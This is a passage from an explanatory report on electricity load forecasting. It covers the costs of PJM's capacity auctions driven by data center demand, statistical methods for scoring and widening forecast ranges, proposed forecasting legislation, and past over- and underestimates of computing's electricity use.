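Total charges rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in the first of these jumps. FirstEnergy, which owns several utilities in the region, said its customers' bills would rise 11 to 20 percent as a result, according to Utility Dive.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, blames data centers for much of the increase. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $29.4 billion (46 percent) of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions. In the most recent auction, held in mid-2026, their share was $6.3 billion of $16.4 billion. These figures measure how much data centers raised capacity costs for everyone, because extra demand raises the price of every megawatt PJM buys.

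Most of the $29.4 billion depends on the forecast. Utility Dive reported that, over the first three of the four auctions, the monitor attributed $21.3 billion of the $47.2 billion total to expected load beyond that of existing data centers. The $29.4 billion is not the cost of a forecasting error, though, because the region will need the capacity if the data centers open on schedule.

Customers would have paid even more without a price cap, which PJM introduced after the first jump. PJM estimated that the latest auction would otherwise have cleared at $554.72 and cost about $29.7 billion, according to Power Magazine. Despite the high prices, PJM secured a reserve margin of only 14.4 percent in the auction for 2027/28, the first time it had fallen short of its requirement.

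### Should PJM take data centers out of the auction?

In August 2026 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked PJM to be ready to lower the forecast behind its December auction. Its letter, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), cited Exelon's cut as a sign that the forecast was too high. The office also objected that PJM would buy capacity about two months before publishing a better-vetted forecast.

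PJM's chief executive refused to change the forecast. Mills (2026) replied that doing so would need special permission from FERC and create uncertainty about the auction. Mills wrote that the change would not lower bills either, because demand would have to fall substantially before the price dropped below the cap. Mills added that a plan then before FERC would remove new large loads from the auction unless they brought their own capacity.

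That plan removes less than the customer advocates want. In a letter to state legislators, PJM (2026) defined the excluded loads as those added since the forecast for the 2028/29 auction. If that forecast counted a data center that will never open, the plan would apparently leave it in. A stricter proposal from Monitoring Analytics (2026) in June would have removed all data center load not yet running on June 1, 2026. Those data centers would have to bring their own generation, buy capacity in a separate auction or accept being cut off when power is short.

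On November 18, advocates from several states asked PJM to delay the auction. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* that the market monitor also wanted a delay, and that both the monitor and the advocates warned of billions in unnecessary costs and a threat to reliability. PJM's board declined. Its chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that a delay so close to the auction "would be disruptive to the markets as a whole". She also pointed to the price cap and warned that removing data center demand could leave the region with less capacity and a weaker grid.

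The advocates for Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio then asked FERC on November 27 to postpone the December 9 auction and order a separate one for data centers, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). PJM's lawyers replied that such a large change "cannot reasonably be resolved through an emergency proceeding", and that uncertainty about data centers was no different from other uncertainties in PJM's forecasts.

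PJM's objection about timing is reasonable, but it is weakened by the fact that PJM got FERC's approval in 2024 to delay three auctions by about six months each. The comparison with other uncertainties is less convincing, because an ordinary economic forecast can be wrong by a few percent, while a single company removed 7 GW of likely projects from its list in about half a year.

Mills's point about bills is correct for a small cut in the forecast. In the latest auction, customers would have saved nothing unless a lower forecast had brought the uncapped price down from $555 to below the $325 cap. His point doesn't hold for removing data centers altogether, which the monitor's figures imply would have saved $6.3 billion even with the cap. A forecast that is too high can also cost customers money outside the main auction. PJM planned a separate "backstop" purchase of new capacity to cover the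 shortfall of about 6.8 GW from the 2028/29 auction, and the size of that shortfall depended on the forecast.

Much of the $6.3 billion would remain if PJM held two auctions, because data centers that open would still need power, but they would pay for more of it themselves. The dispute is therefore partly about who should pay for load that everyone expects, and a more accurate forecast would not settle that. But paying for capacity in a separate auction would give data center companies a reason to request only what they intend to use.

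## Which methods reduce bias and give ranges that hold?

Making data center companies pay for the capacity they request would remove one reason for high forecasts, but forecasters with nothing to gain have also been badly wrong. Better methods could bring their forecasts closer to the outcome or put realistic ranges around them, and the evidence is better for ranges. Ranges based on a forecaster's own past errors have scored better than EIA's high and low scenarios, while subtracting the past bias from a new forecast has usually made it less accurate. Even the better ranges would have missed the slowdown after 2005, because the earlier errors were all smaller than the ones that followed.

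### Scoring a range

The simplest test of calibration, the coverage check, counts how many outcomes fell inside the forecast ranges. The count is weak evidence of calibration when there are few independent outcomes. With five, well-calibrated 80 percent ranges will contain three or fewer about 26 percent of the time. Ranges that have only a 50 percent chance of containing each outcome will still contain at least four about 19 percent of the time.

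The coverage check also ignores width, which the pinball loss takes into account. The pinball loss scores one percentile at a time. If *q* is the forecast for the percentile τ (0.9 for the 90th) and *y* is the outcome, then:

loss = τ × (*y* − *q*) when *y* is above *q*

loss = (1 − τ) × (*q* − *y*) when *y* is below *q*

Suppose load turns out to be 200 GW in nine cases out of ten and 240 GW in the tenth. A 90th-percentile forecast of 220 GW has a loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2 in each of the nine cases and 0.9 × 20 = 18 in the tenth, for an average of 3.6. Load never exceeds a forecast of 260 GW, but that forecast's average loss is higher, at 5.6. A forecast of 190 GW has an average loss of 12.6.

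With τ at 0.9, the loss function penalizes a gigawatt of shortfall nine times as heavily as a gigawatt of excess. The planner's costs in the capacity problem have the same ratio, so the percentile with the lowest expected loss is also the amount of capacity the planner should build.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is twice the average pinball loss over all percentiles, so it scores a whole distribution. Lower scores are better. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so it can compare a distribution with a plain forecast. For example, one forecaster might give equal chances to 180, 200 and 220 GW, while another forecasts only 200 GW. If load turns out to be 160 GW, the first scores 31 and the second 40. If load is exactly 200 GW, the first scores 4.4 and the second 0.

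### Ranges from past errors

A forecaster can build a range from past errors by collecting old forecasts with the same horizon, dividing each actual load by its forecast, and multiplying the new forecast by each ratio. Suppose nine earlier ten-year forecasts gave ratios of 0.80, 0.84, 0.88, 0.91, 0.94, 0.97, 1.00, 1.04 and 1.09, and the new forecast is 200 GW. The results run from 160 to 218 GW, with a median of 188 GW. If the new forecast's ratio is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all ten, it has a one in ten chance of being the lowest and the same chance of being the highest, so 160 to 218 GW is an 80 percent range.

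This version also corrects for past bias by moving the middle from 200 to 188 GW. A forecaster who doubts that the bias will continue can first subtract the median error from every error, which keeps the middle at 200. A third version replaces the list of errors with a bell curve centered on the forecast, using only the errors' standard deviation, 10.8 percent here.

| Method | Low end (GW) | Middle (GW) | High end (GW) |
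|---|---|---|---|
| Past errors as they are | 160 | 188 | 218 |
| Past errors, centered on the forecast | 169 | 200 | 234 |
| Bell curve, centered on the forecast | 176 | 200 | 232 |

Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested all three versions on EIA's forecasts of 18 quantities, including electricity sales, coal production and oil prices. They added a fourth method, which does not use past forecasts and bases the width of the bell curve on how much the quantity itself had changed over periods of the same length. They built the ranges from the record up to 2002 and scored them on the editions from 2003 to 2014, except 2009. The main score was the average CRPS at horizons of two to nine years.

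The bell curve based on past errors did best for nine of the 18 quantities, including electricity sales, and came first or second for 14. The centered errors did best for four quantities and the bell curve based on historical changes for three. The uncentered errors, which include the bias correction, did best only for coal production and residential energy use. For all 18 quantities, the best of the four methods scored significantly better than EIA's scenarios.

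A bell curve did better than the actual list of errors, even though very large errors are more common in energy forecasting than a bell curve implies. Each horizon had at most about 30 errors, so the exact shape of their distribution was partly chance, and that shape did not carry over well to later forecasts.

The method is easy to use, because a reader needs only the standard deviation for each horizon. For electricity sales, Kaack and colleagues give these figures for the editions from 1982 to 2016:

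| Years ahead | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of EIA's error | 1.5% | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 9.0% |

An 80 percent range extends 1.28 standard deviations either way. For a forecast of 4,000 TWh ten years ahead, that is an error of plus or minus 10.3 percent. Dividing the forecast by 1.103 and by 0.897 gives a range of about 3,630 to 4,460 TWh.

Such ranges scored better than the scenarios, but that doesn't show that they contain the actual outcome as often as they should. This is especially true at long horizons, because the test had only five outcomes for each quantity at nine years and two at twelve.

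EIA's reviews allow a harder test. Suppose that each year from 2001 to 2007, EIA had built a range from the ten-year errors it already knew, starting with the 1985 edition. The standard deviation of those errors never exceeded about 5.5 percent, so even a 95 percent range would have allowed for errors of only about 11 percent. The ten-year errors of the 2001 to 2007 editions turned out to be between 12.3 and 18.9 percent, so all seven outcomes would have fallen outside ranges that should fail one time in twenty. The seven misses had largely the same causes, which makes them closer to one failure than to seven, but they came in the years when a wide range would have been most useful.

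### Simulating the causes

Past errors show how wrong a forecaster has been without showing why. Simulation starts from the causes of load and lets each of them vary. Hyndman and Fan (2008), in *Density forecasting for long-term peak electricity demand*, describe a method that forecasters have used for South Australia's peaks since 2007. It starts with a demand model, which in simplified form is:

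log(demand) = calendar effects + temperature effects + population and economic effects + remainder

The model lets the effect of temperature follow a curve instead of a straight line, since a rise from 35 to 40 degrees Celsius adds far more air conditioning than a rise from 20 to 25. The forecasters then generate many possible summers by cutting the historical temperature record into blocks of days and recombining them. Using blocks keeps hot days together, which matters because the fifth day of a heat wave strains the grid more than one hot day on its own. They also assume several future paths for the economy and resample the part of past demand that the model could not explain. Running the model with these inputs produces a distribution of peaks for each future year.

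Hyndman and Fan compared their forecasts with actual demand in one summer, 2007/08. A single summer can reveal a large error, but it cannot show whether 80 percent ranges contain actual demand 80 percent of the time. It also tests a long-range method over only a short period. After more years, forecasters can rerun the old model with actual temperatures and economic figures to find out whether the demand model or the assumed economic paths caused the errors.

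The Australian Energy Market Operator follows similar steps in its *Electricity Demand Forecasting Methodology* (2023). It simulates a base year to find the peak that demand has a given probability of exceeding, then projects that peak forward. The methodology also has a separate section on structural breaks, the lasting changes in demand that a model fitted to older data will miss.

A simulated range covers only the factors the forecaster varies, and PJM varies only the weather. Suppose that, in a forecast of peak demand ten years ahead, weather causes errors with a standard deviation of 4 percent and everything else causes errors with a standard deviation of 8 percent, about the same as EIA's ten-year error for sales. If the two are independent, the total standard deviation is √(4² + 8²), or 8.9 percent. An 80 percent range based on weather alone would extend 5.1 percent either side of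 the forecast and contain the actual peak only about 43 percent of the time.

Forecasters have traditionally worked with monthly or annual figures, which can make forecasts inaccurate and their errors hard to explain, according to Hong, Wilson and Xie in *Long term probabilistic load forecasting and normalization with hourly information*. They found that hourly data gave more accurate long-range forecasts than daily or monthly data. That article compared only single-number forecasts, but Xie, Hong and Kang (2016) later compared full distributions in *From high-resolution data to high-resolution probabilistic load forecasts*. A power cooperative in North Carolina used the hourly method to plan its long-term supply, according to Xie (2016) in *GEFCom2014 Probabilistic Electric Load Forecasting*.

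A year contains 8,760 hours, so hourly data greatly improve the estimate of how load responds to temperature. They don't provide more examples of recessions or new industries. For example, Hyndman and Fan's *Monash Electricity Forecasting Model*, the software for the South Australian method, takes hourly or half-hourly records of demand and temperature, but only seasonal figures for population and the economy.

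Even simulating the weather involves judgment. In a dissertation, Xie criticized forecasters for choosing simulated temperatures without a method they could defend, and compared three ways of doing it. The fixed-date method uses each historical year as it happened. The shifted-date method, which PJM uses, moves each year's weather a few days earlier or later. The bootstrap method resamples pieces of the record, much as Hyndman and Fan do.

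Another approach estimates each percentile of demand directly, by choosing the equation with the lowest pinball loss. *Density forecasting for long-term electricity demand in South Africa using quantile regression* applies it to hourly demand. The forecast distribution closely matched the actual one from 2012 to 2015, which is the paper's reason for expecting the forecast to hold until 2023. Those four years contain about 35,000 hours, but most of the variation in hourly demand comes from the time of day and the season. A forecast can reproduce that pattern well and still be wrong about growth, which the test could check against only four annual figures.

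Machine learning has the same limitation. Researchers now use boosted decision trees, which combine many small rules learned from past data, in long-range probabilistic forecasts. Trees can find complicated relationships between weather and load, but they extrapolate poorly because their predictions stay close to the range of loads they were trained on. Trees trained on PJM's past loads, which peaked at 165 GW, would probably predict too low a peak if load reached the 222 GW that PJM forecasts for 2036. Forecasters can work around this by using trees for the daily pattern and another method for growth, but the long-range error then depends mostly on the second method.

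### Scenarios without probabilities

Many forecasters publish high and low scenarios instead of a distribution. Nobody can test these for calibration without stated probabilities, but we can count how often the outcome fell between them. For the editions from 2003 to 2014, again excluding 2009, Kaack and colleagues took the highest and lowest of all EIA's scenarios in each year. On average across the 18 quantities, only 13.7 percent of the actual values fell between them.

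They also tried a more generous reading, which treats the distance to the farther scenario as one standard deviation, so the outcome should fall within that distance about 68 percent of the time. The best method based on errors or historical changes still did significantly better for 17 of the 18 quantities, all except petroleum consumption.

EIA never intended its scenarios to contain a set share of outcomes. Most of them change one or a few assumptions to show how much each matters, so they cover a narrow range. Suppose four independent causes each move demand with a standard deviation of 4 percent, for a combined standard deviation of 8 percent. Scenarios that change one cause at a time, by one standard deviation, reach only 4 percent either way and would contain the outcome about 38 percent of the time. The gap between EIA's highest and lowest scenarios also varied greatly between editions,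 partly because the number of scenarios changed, which is unrelated to how uncertain the future was.

A planner who needs probabilities can assign them to the scenarios, for instance 25 percent to the low one, 50 percent to the middle one and 25 percent to the high one. The planner can then score the result with the pinball loss, although the score reflects the planner's judgment as well as the scenarios. Kaack and colleagues recommend publishing scenarios together with a range based on past errors. The range gives the likely size of the error, and the scenarios help readers understand which assumptions could cause it. The Western utilities' experience in the 2000s supports this. Growth fell below most of their low forecasts, and they might have seen that risk if they had used a range based on past errors.

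### Simple benchmarks, damped trends and averages

A complicated forecast should at least beat the simplest one, which assumes no change. Kaack and colleagues found that, for the editions from 2003 to 2014, the no-change forecast was more accurate than EIA's Reference case for 10 of the 18 quantities and was clearly the best forecast of electricity sales. A straight line through the latest seven years of data did significantly better than EIA for eight quantities. However, they chose seven years because it worked best in the test, and the no-change forecast benefited from a decade of flat electricity sales. In the 1960s, the no-change forecast would have been too low by about half after ten years.

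A damped trend is a compromise between no change and continued growth. It starts at the recent growth rate *g* and reduces it by the same proportion each year:

growth in year *k* = *g* × φ^*k*

With φ at 0.9, ten years of damped growth add up to about 5.9 years of growth at the original rate. Another compromise is to average two forecasts. The next table shows both methods applied to four of the earlier cases. The last three columns are approximate because they come from rounded growth rates.

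| Forecast | Published | Trend extended | No change | Damped trend | Average of trend and no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEON 1973, for 2000 | +74% | +139% | −65% | −40% | +37% |
| EIA 1995, for 2005 | −10% | +7% | −20% | −6% | −7% |
| EIA 2005, for 2015 | +19% | +17% | −5% | +7% | +6% |
| EIA 2011, for 2021 | +6% | +10% | −1% | +5% | +5% |

Either compromise cuts the average miss for the three EIA forecasts from about 12 percent as published to about 6 percent, and roughly halves the French error. These are good results for methods that need one line of arithmetic, but growth slowed in all four cases, which favors any method that assumes a slowdown. By 2021 growth was already close to zero, so damping it would have barely changed the forecast, which would have missed the upturn.

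Averaging helps when some forecasts are too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel and the average has a smaller error than the typical forecast. The trend and the no-change forecast nearly always err in opposite directions, because growth usually ends up between zero and its old rate. Averaging forecasts that share an assumption helps much less. For example, averaging the Western utilities' load forecasts would not have removed the error in the economic forecasts that most of them bought from one firm.

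### Can a forecaster subtract the past bias?

Reference-class forecasting corrects a new forecast using the errors in similar past forecasts instead of the details of the new one. The forecaster chooses which past forecasts to compare, calculates their average or median error, and adjusts the new forecast by that amount. If utilities' forecasts have been 5 percent too high on average, a new forecast of 200 GW becomes 200 / 1.05, or about 190 GW.

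Correcting a forecast for past bias works only if that bias continues, and in EIA's case it usually didn't. When Kaack and colleagues adjusted the Reference case by the median of earlier errors, it became less accurate for 16 of the 18 quantities, including electricity sales. They also tried giving more weight to errors from similar periods, but this helped only in some cases.

The choice of class matters a great deal too. Here is the same 200 GW forecast, corrected with different sets of EIA's ten-year errors:

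| Reference class | Average error | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 editions, 1985–2011 | +5.2% | 190 GW |
| Editions of 2001–2007 | +16.6% | 172 GW |
| Editions of 1994–1997 | −7.1% | 215 GW |

A forecaster cannot be sure which class a new forecast belongs to. In 2008, the most recent ten-year forecasts that a planner could check were those made from 1994 to 1997, which had been too low. Correcting for that error would have meant raising EIA's new forecasts by about 8 percent. But the forecasts EIA made from 2008 to 2011 turned out to be 8.2 percent too high, so the correction would have doubled the error to about 16 percent.

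It isn't certain that EIA's ten-year forecasts have a lasting bias. Treating the five groups of editions as five observations gives an average error of +4.2 percent with a standard error of 4.0 points, which is quite compatible with no bias. If all 25 errors were independent, their average of +5.2 percent would have a standard error of a little under 2 points and would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The grouping is a judgment, but any reasonable grouping leaves few independent cases.

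Overlap also makes ranges less reliable. If *n* past errors are independent and drawn from the same distribution as the next one, the range from the smallest to the largest has a (*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1) chance of containing the next error. The chance is 92 percent for 25 errors and 67 percent for five. If 25 overlapping errors carry only about as much information as five independent ones, a forecaster who counts all 25 will greatly overestimate the chance that the range holds.

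Correcting for past overestimates can make a forecast worse, and it probably would have done so for PJM's 2021 forecast. By 2021, the record since the 1970s gave good reason to expect overestimates, and the Rocky Mountain Institute had put the excess at about 1 percent for each year ahead. PJM's forecast implied a summer peak of about 152 GW in 2026, which the correction would have lowered to about 145 GW. In January 2026, PJM expected a peak of 156 GW that summer. Against that figure, the original forecast was 3 percent too low and the corrected one would have been 7 percent too low. The newer forecast may be too high, as PJM's forecasts for the following summer have tended to be, but the correction would have helped only if the newer forecast is more than about 5 percent too high.

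PJM's 2021 forecast implied about 155 GW in 2036, 30 percent below the 222 GW in its 2026 forecast. EIA's worst ten-year underestimate since the 1985 edition was 10.3 percent. If load comes anywhere near PJM's new forecast, a range around the 2021 forecast based on EIA's past errors would have been far too narrow.

Past errors are therefore more useful for deciding how wide a range should be than for deciding which way to move the forecast. Even then, they give only a minimum width, because the past contains only a few turning points. Corrections are more likely to work for individual data center projects, because there are many requests and each one succeeds or fails within a few years. Planners can correct for this using realization rates, the share of requested load that arrives.

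### Publishing the errors

All of these methods need a record of past forecast errors. Kaack and colleagues recommended that EIA and other forecasters include the standard deviation of their errors in their retrospective reports. Readers need a separate standard deviation for each forecast horizon to put a range around the newest forecast.

An accuracy report is more useful if the forecaster also keeps the old model and its inputs, so that others can rerun the model and see how much of the error came from the inputs and how much from the model itself. PJM has done such reruns itself, but the Western utilities' plans lacked the detail outsiders would need to rerun their models. PJM also reviewed its data center forecasts separately in 2026.

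Regulators and legislators have started to scrutinize demand forecasts. As chairman of FERC, David Rosner wrote to six regional grid operators to ask how they share good forecasting practices with utilities and avoid counting the same large customer twice. In June 2026 two Ohio state senators proposed closer review of utilities' projections, according to The Times Leader's *Legislation would force review of utility company projections* (2026).

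Congress is considering a national approach, the *Load Forecasting Enhancement Act* (2026), which Troy Balderson, a Republican from Ohio, and Robert Menendez, a Democrat from New Jersey, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 18. The House passed it on September 15 and sent it to the Senate. EPSA's *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026) urged the Senate to act. EPSA has an interest in stricter checks on utility forecasts because it represents companies that build power plants at their own risk and compete with utilities that want customers to pay for new plants.

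As introduced, the bill would give FERC 90 days to divide the country into regions and set up a board for each, with one member from every state utility commission and a FERC commissioner as chair. The boards would study forecasting methods, their accuracy and openness, and whether large customers have made financial commitments. Within a year of the bill becoming law, FERC would have to publish the best practices the boards found and recommend how utilities could use them consistently across states. The boards would then dissolve.

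State regulators would have to decide within two years whether to make the utilities they regulate follow the recommendations, but the bill would let them decline. This step would not apply to utilities whose rates the state does not regulate, such as most city-owned ones, or to utilities in states that had already held a proceeding on a comparable standard. The timetable is tight because states would have to begin, or at least schedule, their review by the same one-year deadline that FERC has for its report.

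The bill as introduced does not require utilities to publish their past forecast errors or to include a range with their forecasts, though FERC could recommend both.

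## How accurate were earlier forecasts of computing's electricity use?

Forecasts of the electricity that computers and data centers use have been both far too high and far too low. In 1999 two writers predicted that computing would take half of US electricity within a decade, but in 2010 data centers used about 2 percent. A 2007 report to Congress overestimated data centers' electricity use in 2011 by at least 47 percent. A 2016 report projected almost no growth, shortly before data centers' use began to climb steeply.

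The figures for actual electricity use are also estimates. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that the United States has no complete inventory of data centers, and that many utilities did not track them as a separate customer type until recently. Most of the figures come from researchers at Berkeley Lab, who count the equipment companies ship and multiply it by the power it draws. They have since lowered their estimate for 2014 from 70 to 58 TWh, so forecast errors of 10 or 20 percent mean little.

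### Half the grid within a decade

In the May 1999 Forbes article "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", Peter Huber and Mark Mills estimated that the internet used 290 TWh a year, about 8 percent of US electricity, and that all computing used about 13 percent. They thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would serve the digital economy within ten years. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the argument that followed.

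That forecast did not fit the article's own figures. Huber and Mills wrote that total electricity use was growing by about 3 percent a year, or 34 percent in a decade. Even if computing had accounted for all of that growth, its share would have risen from 13 percent to only 35 percent. Computing could have reached half only if all other use had shrunk by almost a quarter.

The starting estimate was wrong too. Mills had set out the calculation in a longer report for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal industry association. Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, went through it item by item at Berkeley Lab:

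| Item | Mills (TWh) | Corrected (TWh) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at big internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kilowatts per machine, not 250 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Several websites share a server, which draws 0.3 kilowatts, not 1.5 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Based on minutes of phone use |
| Office computers | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts for a typical computer, not 1,000 |
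| Home computers | 31 | 5 | 200 watts, and 7 hours online a week, not 12 |
| Total, with routers and manufacturing | 295 | about 37 | |

The largest error was in the estimate for mainframes. Mills took the number of mainframes from an industry count of every computer that cost more than $350,000, but assumed each one drew nearly as much power as Berkeley Lab's new supercomputer, which had about 600 processors. Koomey and colleagues started with a typical IBM mainframe rated at 6.4 kilowatts. They halved that because equipment rarely draws its rated power, then multiplied by four to allow for attached equipment and added 50 percent for cooling.

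Some of the corrections were also guesses. Nobody knew how many websites an average server hosted, so Koomey and colleagues assumed five. But measurements supported their figures for personal computers, and they used 200 watts even though they thought the true average was lower.

The memo did not address the growth forecast. The next year, Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, estimated that all office, telephone and network equipment accounted for about 3 percent of US electricity use, including the electricity to manufacture it, compared with Mills's 13 percent. Koomey also cited EIA figures showing that electricity sales had grown by 2.1 percent a year since 1995, as the internet spread, compared with 2.6 percent a year in the ten years before. The sales figures are weaker evidence than the equipment count, because growth in other uses could have slowed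 at the same time.

NASEO, an association of state energy officials, has compared the Forbes forecast with the finding that data centers used about 2 percent of US electricity in 2010. That figure excludes computers in homes and offices, but they could not have used enough to raise the total to the half that Forbes forecast.

### The 2007 report to Congress

The next prominent forecast appeared in *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007), which Koomey, one of the critics, co-wrote for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The report estimated that data centers had used about 61 TWh in 2006, twice as much as in 2000. It projected that use would nearly double again, to more than 100 TWh by 2011, if current trends continued.

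The projection assumed, in IT Jungle's paraphrase, that "no one does much about energy efficiency". This condition was easy to leave out, and a summary in Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency Issues Its Final Report* says only that use "is expected to almost double again".

Data centers' electricity use did not double as projected. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2016) estimated that data centers used 70 TWh in 2014, only 4 percent more than in 2010. This implies about 68 TWh in 2011, so the projection was at least 47 percent too high. Berkeley Lab later lowered its estimate for 2014. If the 2011 figure should also be lowered, the error was larger.

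Efficiency did improve, so the 2007 projection's condition was not met, but that only partly explains the error. Companies also bought fewer new servers than the trend implied. Shipments grew by 15 percent a year from 2000 to 2005 but by only 5 percent a year over the next five years, partly because they fell in 2009, probably due to the recession. The projection therefore went wrong in much the same way as the Western utilities' forecasts from those years.

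### Output times energy per unit

Computing is harder to forecast than most uses of electricity because both factors in this identity change fast:

energy use = computing output × energy per unit of output

A 2020 study by Masanet and colleagues found that energy use by the world's data centers stayed nearly flat from 2010 to 2018 while their computing output rose about sixfold. Output therefore grew about 25 percent a year, so energy per unit of output must have fallen by about 20 percent a year (1.25 × 0.80 = 1). EIA's total energy forecasts also depend on the product of two such factors, GDP and energy intensity, but those usually change by a few percent a year.

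The next table starts from those two rates and changes each by five percentage points.

| Yearly growth in output | Yearly fall in energy per unit | Energy use after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.5 |
| 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| 25% | 15% | 1.8 |
| 30% | 15% | 2.7 |

If a forecaster expects output to grow by 25 percent a year and it grows by 30 percent, the error is fairly small by industry standards, but after ten years the energy forecast will be a third too low. If energy use per unit of output also falls more slowly than expected, actual use could be 2.7 times the forecast.

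Leaving out the second factor causes a much larger error. Huber and Mills wrote that it took a pound of coal to create, store and move two megabytes of data, and that internet traffic was doubling every three months, which is sixteenfold growth in a year. If each megabyte had kept needing the same amount of coal, the internet would have gone from using 8 percent of US electricity to using more than the country's entire supply within a year. By the article's own figures, then, energy per megabyte had to be falling very fast.

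Some later forecasts also relied on data traffic. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) contrasts "bottom-up" studies, which count equipment, with extrapolations, which extend an estimate for one year, often in proportion to traffic. It classes Andrae and Edler's 2015 projection of computing's global electricity use to 2030 as an extrapolation. Nobody can check that projection against 2030 yet, but the method compounds any error in the starting estimate. It also assumes a stable link between traffic and electricity use, and that link has loosened over time. Bottom-up studies have historically shown slower growth than extrapolations.

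Forecasters also can't treat the two factors as independent, because people use more computing when it becomes cheaper. Shehabi (2025) notes in *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report* that more efficient graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, currently lead directly to larger AI models. So if next year's chips will use half the energy per calculation, a forecaster can't simply halve the energy forecast.

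### What kept use flat in the 2010s

Bottom-up studies break energy per unit into parts that researchers can check separately. In the method that Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, describe for ordinary servers:

average power of a server = idle power + utilization × (maximum power − idle power)

electricity use = number of servers × average power × 8,760 hours × PUE

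Utilization is the server's average workload as a share of its maximum. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 2, cooling and other overhead use as much electricity as the computers. The full model includes storage and network equipment as well as servers.

Virtualization, which lets one physical server do the work of several, raised utilization. Suppose a company runs ten servers at 10 percent of capacity, and each draws 150 watts when idle and 300 watts at full load. Each server then draws 165 watts on average, or 1,650 watts for all ten. Two servers running at 50 percent of capacity can do the same work with 225 watts each, or 450 watts in total. The company saves 73 percent of the electricity without buying more efficient chips, because it no longer powers eight mostly idle machines.

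The move to larger facilities spread this saving. After 2010, nearly all the growth in server shipments went to "hyperscale" data centers, very large facilities that need fewer servers because they run them at high utilization. Growth in total shipments slowed to 3 percent a year. Berkeley Lab (2016) projected that the number of installed servers would rise by only 40 percent between 2010 and 2020, even as the services they provided grew far more.

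Better cooling reduced the overhead. Shehabi's slides say a PUE of 2 to 3 was common at the time of the 2007 report. If the company in the example also moved its two servers from a building with a PUE of 2 to one with a PUE of 1.2, its total use would fall 84 percent, from 3,300 to 540 watts. Servers also began drawing less power when idle, and disk drives and network ports became more efficient.

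In the 2016 report, Shehabi and colleagues calculated that if these improvements had stopped in 2010, data centers would have needed over 600 TWh more during the following decade. This figure probably overstates how much electricity the improvements saved, because companies facing much higher electricity bills would have bought less computing. Nearly half of the decade was also still in the future when they published it.

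### The miss in the other direction

Shehabi and colleagues expected the plateau to last. Their main scenario, Current Trends, had data centers using about 73 TWh in 2020. They also published five scenarios with faster efficiency gains, the lowest at about 40 TWh. Their only higher figure assumed that efficiency had stayed at its 2010 level, which had not happened. A planner who used the main scenario and the five lower ones as a range would have had no warning of rapid growth.

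Data centers' electricity use began growing again in 2017, a year after the 2016 report. In the 2024 report, Shehabi and colleagues estimated that data centers used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, when they accounted for 4.4 percent of US electricity use.

Comparing the 73 TWh forecast for 2020 with the 176 TWh estimate for 2023 exaggerates the forecast's error, because the estimate includes three more years of growth. Use in 2020 was at least 76 TWh. It was probably no more than about 106 TWh, the level it would have reached by growing at a constant rate from 2018 to 2023, because growth was speeding up over that period. The forecast for 2020 was therefore between 4 and 31 percent too low. Extending its trend to 2023 would have given about 74 TWh, which is 58 percent below the estimate for that year.

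The 2016 report underestimated growth, but its starting estimate was too high, which hid part of the error. Berkeley Lab (2025) gives a revised figure of 58 TWh for 2014, compared with 70 TWh in the 2016 report. Applying the forecast growth of 4 percent over six years to 58 TWh gives only 60 TWh for 2020, and actual use was already well above that in 2018. The starting estimate was too high partly because the researchers assumed in their bottom-up model that the power draw of the largest servers would keep rising by a fixed percentage each year. The modeled draw reached levels that no manufacturer's servers have matched since.

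Shehabi and colleagues attribute the forecast error to AI, which the 2016 scenarios left out. Servers with GPUs for AI used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. But conventional servers' electricity use also doubled, from about 30 to nearly 60 TWh. AI therefore accounts for somewhat more than half of the increase in servers' electricity use, and the forecast of a continued plateau would have been too low even without AI.

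The newest estimate is slightly lower. Smith and colleagues put 2024 use at 192 TWh, or 4.7 percent of US electricity, and calculate that this was 14 percent more than in 2023. That implies about 168 TWh for 2023 instead of 176. They lowered the figures mainly because market researchers had reduced their count of GPUs shipped, and because new information suggested that servers answering users' requests are less busy than previously assumed. The revision does not change the direction of the 2016 error.

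Shehabi describes the reports of 2007, 2016 and 2024 as marking turning points. The 2007 report came after computing's electricity use had doubled, and it raised the possibility of another doubling. The 2016 report followed a plateau and projected that it would continue. Forecasts of total load also lag behind changes in trend, but in computing such a change can double demand within a few years.

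### Why the same gains could not offset AI

Some of the savings of the 2010s came from lowering PUE, which can't fall below 1. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers serving AI already averaged 1.145 in 2024, so eliminating all their cooling and other overhead would save at most 13 percent of their electricity. The average for all US data centers was 1.45, and lowering that to the AI facilities' average would save about 21 percent. That would offset less than two years of growth at the 2024 rate.

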